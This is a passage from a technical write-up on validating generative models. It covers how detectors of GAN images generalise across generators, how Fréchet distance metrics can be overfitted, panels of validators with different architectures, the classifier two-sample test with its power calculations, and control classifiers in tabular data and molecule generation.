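Earlier, *What makes fake images detectable?* (2020) found a similar replacement when it adjusted PGAN, an already trained GAN, to fool a classifier. The classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to below 65%, but accuracy recovered with a second classifier trained on the adjusted generator's images. The second classifier relied less on the background and more on facial features than the first. The first classifier's average precision, which does not depend on a fixed cut-off between "real" and "generated", was less sensitive to the adjustment than its accuracy. Some of the apparent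 success therefore came from moving images across the cut-off, which is a reason to check a measure that doesn't use one alongside accuracy.

### What a classifier learns from one generator

The round 1 classifiers missed ordinary StyleGAN2 images because they had learned only the artefacts of the generators they were trained on. Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, found the same problem across many more generators, including GANs and diffusion models. For each of 40 combinations of generator and dataset, they trained a small ResNet on 45,000 real and 45,000 generated images, then tested it on images from other generators.

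They repeated the experiment with vision transformers, and with classifiers that received DINOv2 features instead of the images. The table shows the average percentage of generated images that the classifiers detected.

| Dataset | ResNet, own generator | ResNet, other generators | Transformer, other generators | DINOv2 features, other generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms (LSUN) | 93.0 | 22.9 | 51.7 | 84.9 |
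| ImageNet | 91.1 | 14.4 | 24.3 | 72.9 |
| Faces (FFHQ) | 99.5 | 0.03 | 15.2 | 77.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.5 | 31.0 | 48.8 | 70.4 |

The ResNets accepted most images from other generators as real, including nearly all of the faces. A classifier that had learned what real images look like should have rejected them, and one that could not tell should have rejected about half. Ristori and colleagues infer that such a classifier detects the artefacts of the generator it was trained on and labels everything else real. The ResNets generalized better when they were trained on generators whose images people often mistook for real.

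Comparing two generators using a classifier trained on only one of them is therefore unsafe. If the skin-lesion team trained a classifier to separate real lesions from generator A's output, that classifier might accept nearly all of generator B's images, however poor they were. Using DINOv2 features would reduce this risk considerably, but classifiers that used them still missed 15% to 30% of the images from other generators.

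Some detectors designed to work on unknown generators do much better. One in *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) trained only on images from a single type of GAN, ProGAN, and averaged 97.3% accuracy across the generators in a standard benchmark. So a classifier trained on one type of generator doesn't have to fail on others. But the results vary widely:

- *R²BD* (2026) reports that a detector called DIRE reached 98.30% accuracy on StyleGAN2, the GAN it had trained on, and 65.68% on other GANs.
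- In *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), the accuracy of ten detectors on BigGAN images ranged from 45.9% to 98.3%, with real and generated images weighted equally.
- A detector called NPR, trained on diffusion images in *Leveraging Arbitrary Data Sources for AI-Generated Image Detection Without Sacrificing Generalization* (2026), recognized nearly all real images but on some datasets detected almost no generated ones.
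- In *Harnessing CLIP and DINO* (2026), every detector missed more than half of the faces from eight recent generators, on average, before it had trained on any of their images.

Training on more varied generated images can make a detector more accurate. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) retrained a ResNet-50 detector on diffusion images of kinds that ordinary sampling rarely produces. The detector's average accuracy rose by 14.6% in the first round of retraining, but by only 1.3% and 0.7% in the next two.

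### Easy to detect, but not necessarily worse

A classifier's success in separating real from generated images shows that they differ, but not how much the difference matters. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied this mainly with diffusion models. A ResNet-50 separated ImageNet photographs from images generated by U-ViT-H/2 with 99.95% accuracy, although the model's FID was only 2.29. With only the central 16×16 pixels of each image, accuracy was still 99.78%. In a control where both sets of images came from the same model, accuracy stayed between 50% and 51%.

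GAN images were just as easy to detect. In the supplement to *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?*, classifiers with three different architectures distinguished StyleGAN-XL's images from ImageNet photographs with 96.85% to 99.95% accuracy. The proposed explanation is that a GAN's discriminator has to adapt to a generator that keeps changing, while a separate classifier can learn from a fixed set of images.

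The classifiers were much less successful at separating two sizes of one diffusion model. EDM2-XXL has a better FID than EDM2-XS (1.81 against 2.91), but ResNet-50 told their images apart with only 74.91% accuracy, and the other two architectures stayed below 60%. By contrast, ResNet-50 reached 99.66% on two differently designed models, U-ViT-H/2 and DiT-XL/2, although their FIDs were nearly equal and human participants did little better than chance. You et al. attribute the low accuracy on the EDM2 models to their shared design and training, which lead them to learn similar distributions. A classifier may therefore respond more strongly to a generator's design than to the quality of its images.

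Low accuracy can also reflect a weakness in the classifier. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch distinguished real CIFAR-10 images from images generated by the diffusion model EDM with 56.13% accuracy. When pretrained on ImageNet, it reached 96.25% on the same task.

You et al. also used a classifier to guide a diffusion model towards images that the classifier would label as real. The share of images identified as generated fell from 96.19% to 79.88%, which they interpret as an improvement in realism. They may be right, but Pathak and Dufour's generators achieved a far larger fall with almost no change in FID. If a new classifier trained on the guided images could still detect them as easily as before, the guidance would probably have replaced some artefacts with others.

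## Scoring with validators of different architectures

Generators that Pathak and Dufour trained against ResNet-50 fooled other ResNet-50s far more often than they fooled Inception-v3. A team can check its own generators for the same pattern by scoring their images with several existing networks and putting the results in a matrix. Each row is a generator, labelled with the validator the team trained or selected it against, and each column is a validator used for scoring. An extra row gives the original generator's scores for comparison.

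Suppose the skin-lesion team trains its generator further against network A, and the distance between generated and real images falls by 60% when measured with A. If the distance also falls by about 50% under networks B and C, most of the improvement is probably real. If it barely changes under B and C, the generator has mainly become fitted to A. If it rises under B and C, the training has made the images worse in a way that A does not detect.

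If validator B closely resembles validator A, a gain under B alone is only weak evidence that the generated data is good. But if there is no gain even under such a similar validator, that is strong evidence that the data was fitted to A.

### How FD-loss trains on the metric

*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, which introduced FD-loss, contains a matrix of this kind. Its generators are one-step image models rather than GANs.

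The Fréchet distance is differentiable, so a generator can in principle learn to minimize it, but a training batch is too small to estimate it. Inception gives 2,048 features per image, so the covariance matrix is 2,048 by 2,048. A batch of 1,024 images yields a matrix of rank 1,023 at most, so the estimated variance is zero in about half of all directions, whatever the images look like. Evaluators normally use 50,000 images, but calculating gradients through that many at every step would take far too much computation. Training a small generator called pMF-B on single-batch estimates anyway worsened its FID from 3.31 to 3.84.

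FD-loss estimates the statistics from many batches but computes the gradient from only the current one. Its main version keeps running averages of the generated features' mean μ and second moment M:

$$\mu \leftarrow \beta\mu+(1-\beta)\mu_{\text{batch}},\qquad M \leftarrow \beta M+(1-\beta)M_{\text{batch}},\qquad C=M-\mu\mu^{\top}$$

C is the covariance matrix used in the Fréchet distance. With β = 0.999, each new batch contributes 0.1% of the averages. The generator can change only that contribution, but over many steps it shifts the averages towards those of real images. Fifty epochs of this training lowered pMF-B's FID to 0.81, less than half that of real validation images.

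### The six-network matrix

Distances from different networks are on different scales. Real ImageNet validation images are 1.68 from the training images under Inception, 56.87 under ConvNeXt and 0.04 under MAE. FDr removes the scale by dividing by the distance for real images:

$$\text{FDr}_{\phi}(G)=\frac{\text{FD}_{\phi}(G,T)}{\text{FD}_{\phi}(V,T)},\qquad \text{FDr}^6(G)=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\text{FDr}_{\phi_i}(G)$$

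Here φ is the feature network, G the generated images, T the training images and V the validation images. FDr⁶ is the average over six networks.

The table shows FDr for pMF-B after 50 epochs of further training on one network at a time. Lower is better, and real validation images score 1.0 in every column. Bold marks the cells where the same network was used for both training and scoring.

| Trained on | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP | CLIP | FDr⁶ |
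|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | **0.48** | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.98 | **0.34** | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.14 | **2.11** | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 1.92 | 5.30 | **1.11** | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | **3.61** | 10.84 | 5.85 |

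Training on Inception cut FDr by 76% under Inception, 35% under ConvNeXt, 16% under SigLIP and 10% under CLIP. FDr fell under all six networks, so the improvement did not come only from exploiting Inception. But someone who looked only at Inception would have greatly overestimated it.

The gains from training on ConvNeXt carried over better to other networks. FDr fell by about half under Inception and DINOv2 and by 44% under SigLIP, but by only 16% under CLIP. Training on a convolutional network therefore does not always produce gains limited to that network.

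Training on any of the three transformers (DINOv2, MAE and SigLIP) worsened FDr under Inception and raised FID from 3.31 to between 4.89 and 7.71. A team that relied on FID would have rejected all three generators, yet the researchers judged from example images that they drew objects better than the one trained on Inception. The Inception Score, for which higher is nominally better, rose from 254.6 to between 344.0 and 399.4, even though it uses the same network as FID. Real validation images score 232.2, so the higher scores don't clearly mean better images.

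### When the other networks get worse

In the matrix, training on Inception helped under every network, but this did not hold for other generators. The next table compares FID and FDr⁶ before and after 100 epochs of training on Inception alone.

| Generator | FID before | FID after | FDr⁶ before | FDr⁶ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-B | 3.31 | 0.77 | 13.70 | 10.66 |
| iMF-B | 3.45 | 0.79 | 15.29 | 11.34 |
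| JiT-B | 3.71 | 0.76 | 15.65 | 22.48 |
| JiT-L | 2.59 | 0.73 | 10.73 | 12.75 |
| JiT-H | 1.97 | 0.72 | 7.66 | 10.18 |

FID does not show that JiT-B differs from the first two generators, but JiT-B's FDr⁶ worsened by 44%. JiT-B is also the generator in which Gao and colleagues, who proposed AdvFD, observed Fréchet hacking.

The original JiT generators evaluate the network 200 times for each image, while the retrained versions do so once. With a single evaluation, the original JiT-L had an FID of 291.59 and an FDr⁶ of 214.75, so training on Inception greatly improved its one-step generation. But in a 50-epoch run, the retrained JiT-L had an FDr of 15.28 under MAE, worse than the 8.07 of the 200-evaluation original, so it would be a mistake to conclude from FID that the one-step version is better.

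*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* also describes a stress test that optimized pMF-B for Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times higher than usual. The Inception Score reached 660, nearly three times that of real images, which is suspicious in itself. FID was 2.09, which is unremarkable but better than the original generator's. But FDr⁶ rose from 13.70 to 50.66, and the images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours.

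A generator could improve its FDr⁶ by exploiting the networks in the panel, so the researchers also asked people to compare images. In each trial, a participant saw two unlabelled grids of nine images from the same ImageNet class and chose the one with higher visual fidelity, or a tie. Seventeen people cast 2,929 valid votes. In all three generator families, they preferred the versions trained on SigLIP, Inception and MAE together to the originals. They also preferred real photographs to pMF-H, the strongest generator in the study. FDr⁶ also ranks the photographs ahead of pMF-H (1.0 and 1.89), while FID ranks pMF-H ahead of the photographs (0.77 and 1.68).

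The study is a limited test of the matrix. Participants never compared the generators trained on single networks, so their votes don't show whether training on SigLIP produces better images than training on Inception. Nine images at a time are also too few to reveal much about missing variety. Each participant cast about 172 votes on average, so the result depends on the tastes of a few people.

### Architecture or training labels?

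The six networks differ in more than architecture, so the matrix does not establish that convolutional networks share errors with each other and not with transformers.

| Network | Design | What it learned to do | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Convolutional | Predict ImageNet classes | Average over the image |
| ConvNeXt V2 | Convolutional | Fill in hidden parts of images, then predict ImageNet classes | Average over the image |
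| MAE | Transformer | Fill in hidden parts of images | Summary token |
| DINOv2 | Transformer | Recognize altered views of the same image | Summary token |
| SigLIP 2 | Transformer | Match images with captions | Summary token |
| CLIP | Transformer | Match images with captions | Summary token |

A summary token is an extra element that a transformer uses to collect information from the whole image. The study classes ConvNeXt as self-supervised (trained without labels), but the name of the version it used shows that the network was later fine-tuned on ImageNet labels.

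The two convolutional networks are therefore also the only two that learned ImageNet classes and whose features are averages over the image. Any of these similarities could explain why generators trained on one do well under the other, so the matrix cannot isolate the effect of architecture.

Adding columns for a transformer trained on ImageNet labels and a convolutional network trained on captions would help separate the effect of labels from that of architecture. If a generator trained on Inception improved greatly under the transformer but not under the convolutional network, labels would be the better explanation. This is plausible, given how much of the spurious gain from the Inception-based filter also appeared under ResNet-50.

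If a team only wants to know whether an improvement carries over, it can use validators that differ in every respect, and the confound matters less. It matters more if the team can add only one validator and has to decide which difference is most important.

### ScoreGAN

Lee and Seok (2020), in *Score-Guided Generative Adversarial Networks*, applied a simpler version of this check to a GAN. They wanted to use the Inception Score in training but avoid the adversarial examples that Barratt and Sharma had produced by maximizing it directly. Their ScoreGAN therefore calculates the same formula with MobileNet, a small classifier designed for phones, and adds the result to the ordinary GAN objective with a weight of 0.5. They also capped the score at the value for real images:

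$$\min\{\text{IS}_{\text{MobileNet}}(\text{real}),\ \text{IS}_{\text{MobileNet}}(\text{generated})\}$$

Once the generated images match the real ones on this score, the term stops changing and no longer affects the generator.

Lee and Seok then evaluated the finished generator with Inception. The generator achieved an Inception Score of 10.36 on CIFAR-10 and an FID of 13.98 on CIFAR-100. They argued that a high score from a network not used in training would show that the generator had learned real features instead of overfitting.

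The result makes it unlikely that the generator exploited quirks found only in MobileNet's weights. But MobileNet and Inception are both convolutional networks trained to predict ImageNet classes, so they probably share other errors. Adding FID does not help much because it also uses Inception. Pathak and Dufour's generators trained against MobileNetV2, a later version of MobileNet, also partly fooled Inception-v3.

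The score of 10.36 is also hard to interpret by itself. It lies between the two scores that Barratt and Sharma got for real CIFAR-10 images with different versions of Inception, so ScoreGAN's images may have scored slightly below or slightly above real ones. A network trained without class labels would have been a stronger test.

### Tree-based validators for tables

GANs also produce tables, such as patient records or bank transactions, and people find it hard to judge by eye whether a row is realistic. Researchers often train a classifier to separate real rows from synthetic ones and report its AUC. The AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a random synthetic row as more likely to be synthetic than a random real row. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 1.0 means it separates the rows perfectly.

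Zein and Urvoy (2022), in *Tabular Data Generation*, tested whether classifiers could tell real data from the output of three generators: a GAN (CTGAN), a variational autoencoder (TVAE), and a statistical model. The four classifiers were a small neural network, a random forest, and two versions of gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. On eight real datasets, every classifier had an AUC above 0.80, and the strongest, the gradient boosting method XGBoost, was always above 0.92. Zein and Urvoy note that a GAN can fool its own discriminator and still do badly on this test.

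Much of the evidence was in numerical columns, whose values often pile up at a few points. *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* (Kapar, Koenen and Jullum, 2025) gives an example from census records. Education level is always a whole number in the real data, but the diffusion model TabSyn also generated fractions. A decision tree can isolate the values between 9 and 10 with two splits. Logistic regression gives each column a single weight, so it can only learn that suspicion rises or falls as the value increases.

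Logistic regression can miss an obvious difference. Suppose two yes/no columns always agree in the real data, with half the rows "yes, yes" and half "no, no". A generator fills in each column at random, so half of its rows contain a mismatch. "Yes" makes up half of each column in both datasets, so logistic regression can't separate them and its AUC is 0.5. A tree that checks both columns can label every mismatch synthetic, which gives an AUC of 0.75.

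A validator with a different architecture is useless if it is too weak. Kapar and colleagues found that tuned XGBoost consistently outperformed logistic regression and random forests across six generators and eleven datasets.

XGBoost is also a good check on neural generators because its output changes only when a value crosses a threshold, which gives a generator no useful gradient to train on. A team can still fit a generator to XGBoost by trying many configurations and using XGBoost's score to choose one. Kindji, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues (2024) did this on 16 datasets in *Under the Hood of Tabular Data Generation Models*, usually trying 300 configurations for each split of the data and choosing by XGBoost's AUC. They also recorded measures that they had not tuned for. The table gives medians with default settings and after tuning.

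| Generator | XGBoost AUC (lower is better) | Usefulness for training CatBoost | Similarity of single columns | Similarity of column pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN | 0.99 → 0.83 | 0.47 → 0.69 | 0.88 → 0.97 | 0.83 → 0.91 |
| TVAE | 0.98 → 0.81 | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.80 → 0.92 |
| TabDDPM | 0.77 → 0.67 | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.92 → 0.93 |
| TabSyn | 0.71 → 0.64 | 0.57 → 0.68 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.93 |

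Nearly all the other measures improved or stayed the same, so selecting with XGBoost seems to have produced better tables. CatBoost is a weak check on this because it is also a gradient-boosting method. The two similarity measures are more convincing because they involve no classifier. A neural network trained to detect the tuned tables would still have been a useful additional check.

None of these measures penalizes copying. When Kindji and colleagues scored the training data as if it were synthetic, XGBoost's AUC was a perfect 0.50 and the other measures were high, so they also counted how many synthetic rows lay closer to the training data than to the test data.

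XGBoost is not the best validator for every task. *Synthetic Tabular Data Detection In the Wild* (Kindji et al., 2025) tested detectors on tables that were not in their training data. XGBoost performed at chance, with an AUC between 0.49 and 0.51. A transformer reached 0.60, as did logistic regression when the rows were split into three-character fragments of text. With three-word fragments, logistic regression fell to 0.50, so the input format mattered at least as much as the type of classifier.

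The input format can also give apparently different validators the same blind spot. *Privately Fine-Tuned LLMs Preserve Temporal Dynamics in Tabular Data* (2026), for example, uses logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost as detectors, but first converts each table into a single list of numbers with one embedding model, so all three detectors miss whatever that model leaves out.

A tree-based validator can also have the same architecture as the generator. *XGenBoost* (2026) uses XGBoost to generate tables. An XGBoost detector might overlook some of the same differences between real and generated data as such a generator, so a neural network would be a better second validator.

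### Choosing a panel

A team can list every network that influenced its generator, including any used for filtering, selection or pretrained features, and then look for validators that differ from all of them. Validators can differ in architecture, including how they first divide up the image. At least one should have been trained without class labels, and at least one on a different collection of images. For skin lesions, a network trained on medical images might detect problems that all the general-purpose networks miss.

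FD-loss feeds images to SigLIP and MAE at 224 pixels and to Inception at 299, even when the generator produces 512-pixel images, so all three networks may miss the same fine patterns. A team that needs realistic fine detail should also score full-resolution crops.

The team should also check that each candidate validator's score gets worse when a set of real images is degraded, for example by blurring some, adding noise to others and removing some of the variety. It should then retrain the generator at least once to see how much the scores vary by chance. *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated training runs of a one-step generator differed by at most 0.21 in FDr⁶, while the improvement being tested was 0.9 to 1.2.

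The same study shows how to handle a network that influenced training. The new training method used DINOv2, one of the five networks in the main evaluation, and lowered the five-network average from 11.27 to 10.20, a fall of 9.4%. With DINOv2 left out, the average still fell by 8.6%, so most of the gain did not depend on including the training network in the evaluation. Of the other four networks, only CLIP showed no improvement, which the average alone would have hidden.

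An average can hide larger changes in opposite directions. When Li, Huang and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with ConvNeXt, the distance under ConvNeXt improved by 17% and the distance under CLIP worsened by 8%, but the average, FDr⁶, improved by only 1.3%. The separate scores suggest that the generator became more closely fitted to ConvNeXt.

FDr⁶ also gives its six networks very unequal influence. For the original pMF-B, SigLIP and CLIP account for 66% of the total and Inception for 2%. Training on SigLIP could therefore more than double FDr under Inception and still produce the best FDr⁶ of any single network in the matrix. Training on SigLIP lowers FDr⁶ by 57%, compared with 21% for training on Inception, but it lowers the geometric mean, which treats equal percentage changes equally, by 40%, compared with 38%. The choice of average can decide which generator appears better, so a team should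 report every column and examine the worst one.

A fixed panel also becomes less useful once people know which networks it contains. Someone could use FD-loss to train on all six at once. Even partial overlap can change a ranking. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* reports an FDr⁶ of 2.65 for JiT-H after training on SigLIP, Inception and MAE, which beats the diffusion model REPA-E's 3.04. But on the three networks JiT-H did not train on, it averages 4.44 and REPA-E averages 3.33. JiT-H scores 0.43 under MAE, better than real photographs, and 10.37 under CLIP.

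## Held-out and newly trained validators

Someone who knows which networks are in a panel can fit a generator to all of them, so a team also needs a validator that its generator could not have been fitted to. The team can set a validator aside before training and use it only to score finished generators, or it can freeze the generator and then train a new classifier to separate its output from real data. People call both methods independent validation, but they detect different errors.

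A held-out validator applies the same standard to every generator, which makes scores easy to compare, but it detects only the errors it already responds to. A newly trained validator can pick up whatever errors the generator still makes. In Pathak and Dufour's experiment with faces, newly trained ResNet-50s detected almost all the images from generators that had fooled held-out ones. However, each generator gets its own classifier, so the scores of two generators are comparable only if the team trains both classifiers in the same way on the same amount of data.

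### Why a GAN's own discriminator is a poor validator

The discriminator is neither held out nor newly trained. The generator learned from its gradients, and both stopped training at the same time. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) showed how quickly a generator can defeat a discriminator that stops learning in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, the paper that introduced BigGAN. When they froze the discriminator partway through training and kept updating the generator, the generator collapsed immediately. The discriminator's loss, normally between 0 and 3, rose above 300.

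Brock and colleagues also tested BigGAN's discriminators on real photographs. The discriminators labelled more than 98% of the ImageNet training images as real, but only 50% to 55% of the validation images, which were not used in training. The researchers concluded that the discriminator memorizes the training set. They did not consider this a fault, because the discriminator is meant to give the generator a useful signal, not to generalize.

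*GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?*, an online discussion of this result, points out that a discriminator that accepted only memorized images would reject nearly every new photograph, so its accuracy should be close to 0%, not 50%. The author tentatively suggests that the network behaves arbitrarily on images unlike those it trained on. A commenter proposes instead that it learns fuzzy patterns around each training image, which might lead it to accept some new photographs, but admits that this is hand-waving.

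Brock and colleagues describe the discriminator's 50% to 55% accuracy on new photographs as no better than random guessing. This is doubtful because the figure leaves out generated images, and the discriminator must have rejected most of those, since its loss approached zero during training. If it accepts 50% of new photographs and 2% of generated images, its accuracy on an equal mixture is 74%. The result is strong evidence of overfitting, but it doesn't show that the discriminator learned nothing general.

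On any of these readings, the discriminator would score a generator that copied the training set above one that produced perfect new photographs. It would accept more than 98% of the copied images but only about half of the new ones.

### An independent critic

In *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) trained a second critic purely for evaluation. Their generators were Real NVPs, networks whose steps can be run backwards, so the researchers could also calculate the exact likelihood of any image. They trained some generators to maximize this likelihood and others as Wasserstein GANs.

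The independent critic learned alongside the generator but sent it no gradients. It also learned from validation photographs, which the generator never saw. The critic f gives each image a number, and training pushes the numbers up for real images and down for generated ones. The difference between the two averages estimates the Wasserstein distance, up to a constant factor:

$$\hat W(R,G)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(r_i)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(g_i)$$

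Here the r_i are real photographs from a set R and the g_i are generated images. Danihelka and colleagues calculated this distance for the training, validation and test photographs with the same critic. The generated images contribute equally each time, so any difference comes from the critic's scores for the photographs. If a generator reproduces peculiarities of its training photographs, the critic learns to give those peculiarities low scores, which also lowers the scores of the training photographs. The training set then appears closer to the generated images than the test set does.

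On small CelebA faces, the distance from the generated images to the training set was much smaller than the distance to the test set, under both training methods. The exact likelihoods showed only slight overfitting in the generators trained for likelihood and none in the Wasserstein GANs. Danihelka and colleagues also found that a generator could gradually get worse on the validation photographs, and they warn that looking at samples can then be misleading.

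The critic had a DCGAN-based design, like the critics that trained the Wasserstein GANs, so it may have missed the same errors they did. The new critics that Im and colleagues and Gulrajani and colleagues trained for evaluation may have the same problem. But the comparison between training and test photographs can be made with any kind of validator. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also recommend it for their own test, since images from a generator that has not overfitted should be about equally hard to distinguish from either set.

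### The classifier two-sample test

The classifier two-sample test (C2ST) adds a statistical threshold to the newly trained validator. The evaluator labels equal numbers of real and generated items, shuffles them, and splits them into training and test sets. The evaluator then trains a new classifier on the training set and compares its accuracy on the test set with chance. The real items should not come from the generator's training data, because otherwise a generator that copied that data would appear to succeed.

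If the two distributions are identical, each test item is in effect a fair coin toss. With n test items, the accuracy then has a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{4n}}=\frac{1}{2\sqrt n}$$

Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 items, half of them real and half generated, and labels 530 correctly. The standard deviation of accuracy under chance is 0.0158, so an accuracy of 0.53 is 0.03/0.0158, or about 1.9, standard deviations above chance. Only accuracy above chance counts as evidence that the real and generated data differ. If they didn't differ, an accuracy of at least 0.53 would occur about 3% of the time, so the result just passes the usual 5% threshold.

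The test could easily have missed this difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive its approximate power, the probability of detecting a real difference. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε and α is the significance level, the power is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt n-\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)/2}{\sqrt{1/4-\varepsilon^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies the formula to a classifier with a true accuracy of 0.53, at the 5% level.

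| Test items | Standard deviation under chance | Accuracy needed to detect a difference | Probability of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.558 | 21% |
| 420 | 0.024 | 0.540 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.526 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.508 | Over 99% |

A pass with 200 test items means little, and with 10,000 items even a very small difference between the two sets will cause a fail. Reports should give the classifier's accuracy along with the pass or fail result, because accuracy measures how separable the two sets are.

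These figures assume that the test items are independent. If the skin-lesion team has five photographs of each patient, 1,000 photographs contain less information than the formula implies. If photographs of the same patient appear in both the training and test parts, the classifier could also recognize the patient instead of learning what makes an image real. The team should therefore split its data by patient. It can tune the classifier freely on the training part, but if it picks the best of several classifiers by test accuracy, the 5% threshold no longer holds.

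The opposite problem is a classifier that can tell real images from generated ones no matter how good the generator is. Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained DCGANs of many sizes on bedrooms and faces, some for one pass through the data and others for 200. When their tests used raw pixels, accuracy was almost perfect for every generator, because all the generated images contained faint checkerboard patterns, however good they looked. With features from a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet, the tests distinguished better generators from worse ones. But those features also hide the checkerboard patterns, so these tests miss a real defect.

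High accuracy can also come from many tiny differences. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) warns that the C2ST can be surprisingly high, though correct, when data have many dimensions. Suppose an image's features are independent and normally distributed, and the generator shifts each one by a tenth of a standard deviation. The best possible classifier is only 52% accurate with one feature, but 94% accurate with 1,000.

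### When the classifier finds no difference

An accuracy near 50% may mean that the distributions match or that the classifier is too weak. For an equal mixture, the best accuracy that any classifier could reach is

$$\frac12+\frac{\text{TV}}{2}$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the real and generated distributions. A trained classifier can fall short of this, so its true accuracy gives only a lower bound on the distance. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* includes a comparison of a Gaussian with a mixture of Gaussians, where the known formulas put the best accuracy at 0.65. The distance is therefore 0.30, and a classifier that scored 0.50 on these data would have missed all of it. With real images nobody knows the best accuracy, and a classifier can fall far short of it, as You and colleagues' ResNet-50 did on CIFAR-10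 until they pretrained it.

The skin-lesion team can measure its classifier's weakness by adding a known defect to a known share of one of two sets of unseen real photographs. It then runs the whole test, including the training, on the two sets. If a perfectly recognizable defect appears in a share f of the images, the best possible accuracy is 1/2 + f/2, so with a defect in 6% of images the classifier can't exceed 0.53. The same limit applies if a generator is perfect except that it never produces a type of lesion that makes up 6% of the real data. With 1,000 test items, even a perfect classifier would miss either problem about four times in ten.

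A real classifier will do worse than an ideal one, and the team can measure how much worse by planting defects. If the classifier detects blur when 20% of images are blurred but not when 10% are, a pass on generated images doesn't rule out blur in 10% of them. The team should plant several kinds of defect, including the removal of a rare type of lesion and a faint ripple at full resolution. The method covers only the kinds of defect that the team thinks to plant.

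The planted defect can be a whole generator. In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) studied programs that propose new drug molecules. According to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of their work, they built a deliberately useless generator called AddCarbon, which takes a molecule from the training set and inserts one carbon atom. AddCarbon scored 1.000 for novelty because the benchmark checked only for exact copies. It scored 0.871 on a measure based on the Fréchet distance, and only one of the five genuine generators in the comparison did better. Since a generator known to be useless can pass this benchmark, passing it is not evidence that another generator works.

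The team also needs a baseline that compares real images with real images. Lopez-Paz and Oquab ran their test on two samples of papers about Bayesian inference, and it wrongly reported a difference in 0.2% of 500 trials, within the 1% they had allowed. When one sample came from another field, such as neuroscience, the test detected the difference every time. If a team's test separates two random halves of its real data more often than the allowed error rate, the procedure is flawed.

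If the real photographs are JPEG files and the generated ones are PNG files, a classifier can reach high accuracy by detecting compression. Comparing two halves of the real photographs will not reveal this problem. The team can check for it by putting one half through the same resizing and saving steps as the generated images. Any accuracy above chance in telling the halves apart then comes from those steps.

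A held-out validator also needs a baseline score on real images, and the comparison depends on which real images are used. At 128×128 pixels, Brock and colleagues measured an Inception Score of 233 for ImageNet's training images and 166 for its validation images. The Inception network had been trained on the training images and classified them more confidently. BigGAN scored 166.5, about the same as the validation images but far below the training images. The validation images are the fairer baseline, although a generator that copied training images would still get an inflated score because Inception was trained on them.

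### Control scores in molecule generation

A team that optimizes its generator against a classifier can also train closely related classifiers as controls. Renz and colleagues did this with three methods of searching for molecules likely to act on a given protein. Each method optimized a classifier's score, as a GAN's generator does when its loss includes a fixed validator, although none of the three was a GAN.

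For each of three proteins, a set of tested molecules was split in half and three random forests were trained. Each forest's score for a molecule is the share of its trees that classify it as active.

| Classifier | Training data | Random seed | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization | First half | Original | The search maximizes its score |
| Model control | First half | Different | A gap suggests that the search exploits accidents of one model |
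| Data control | Second half | Not matched | A gap suggests that the search exploits accidents of one dataset |

The optimization score rose during the search, while both control scores fell behind. The gap was larger for the data control, whose score sometimes stopped rising or fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting biases of the particular model and data.

In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) questioned this conclusion, which assumes that the three classifiers would agree on ordinary molecules that the first one scores highly. To check this assumption, they set aside 10% of the real molecules before training the classifiers and added chemically similar variants to get smoother estimates. On the highest-scoring of these molecules, the optimization and data control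 scores already differed by about 0.3 on average. For the protein EGFR, molecules with an optimization score of 0.5 to 0.6 had data control scores below 0.2. A search that found more molecules of the same kind would show the same gap without exploiting the first classifier.

They then used the real molecules to predict the control scores each search should have produced, given its optimization scores. The observed control scores never fell below the range that should contain 95% of the predictions. This is a fairly weak test, because the range describes individual molecules while the observed scores are averages. An average could fall well below its expected value and still be within the range.

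In a further experiment, Langevin and colleagues repeated the searches on two tasks where the classifiers agreed on real molecules. For one, they matched the two halves of the data molecule by molecule. For the other, they used more trees and required at least three molecules in each final branch instead of one. The gap almost disappeared. But they also started the searches from the molecules they had set aside, rather than from a random selection from a large chemical database, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from better classifiers. They acknowledge that exploitation remains possible.

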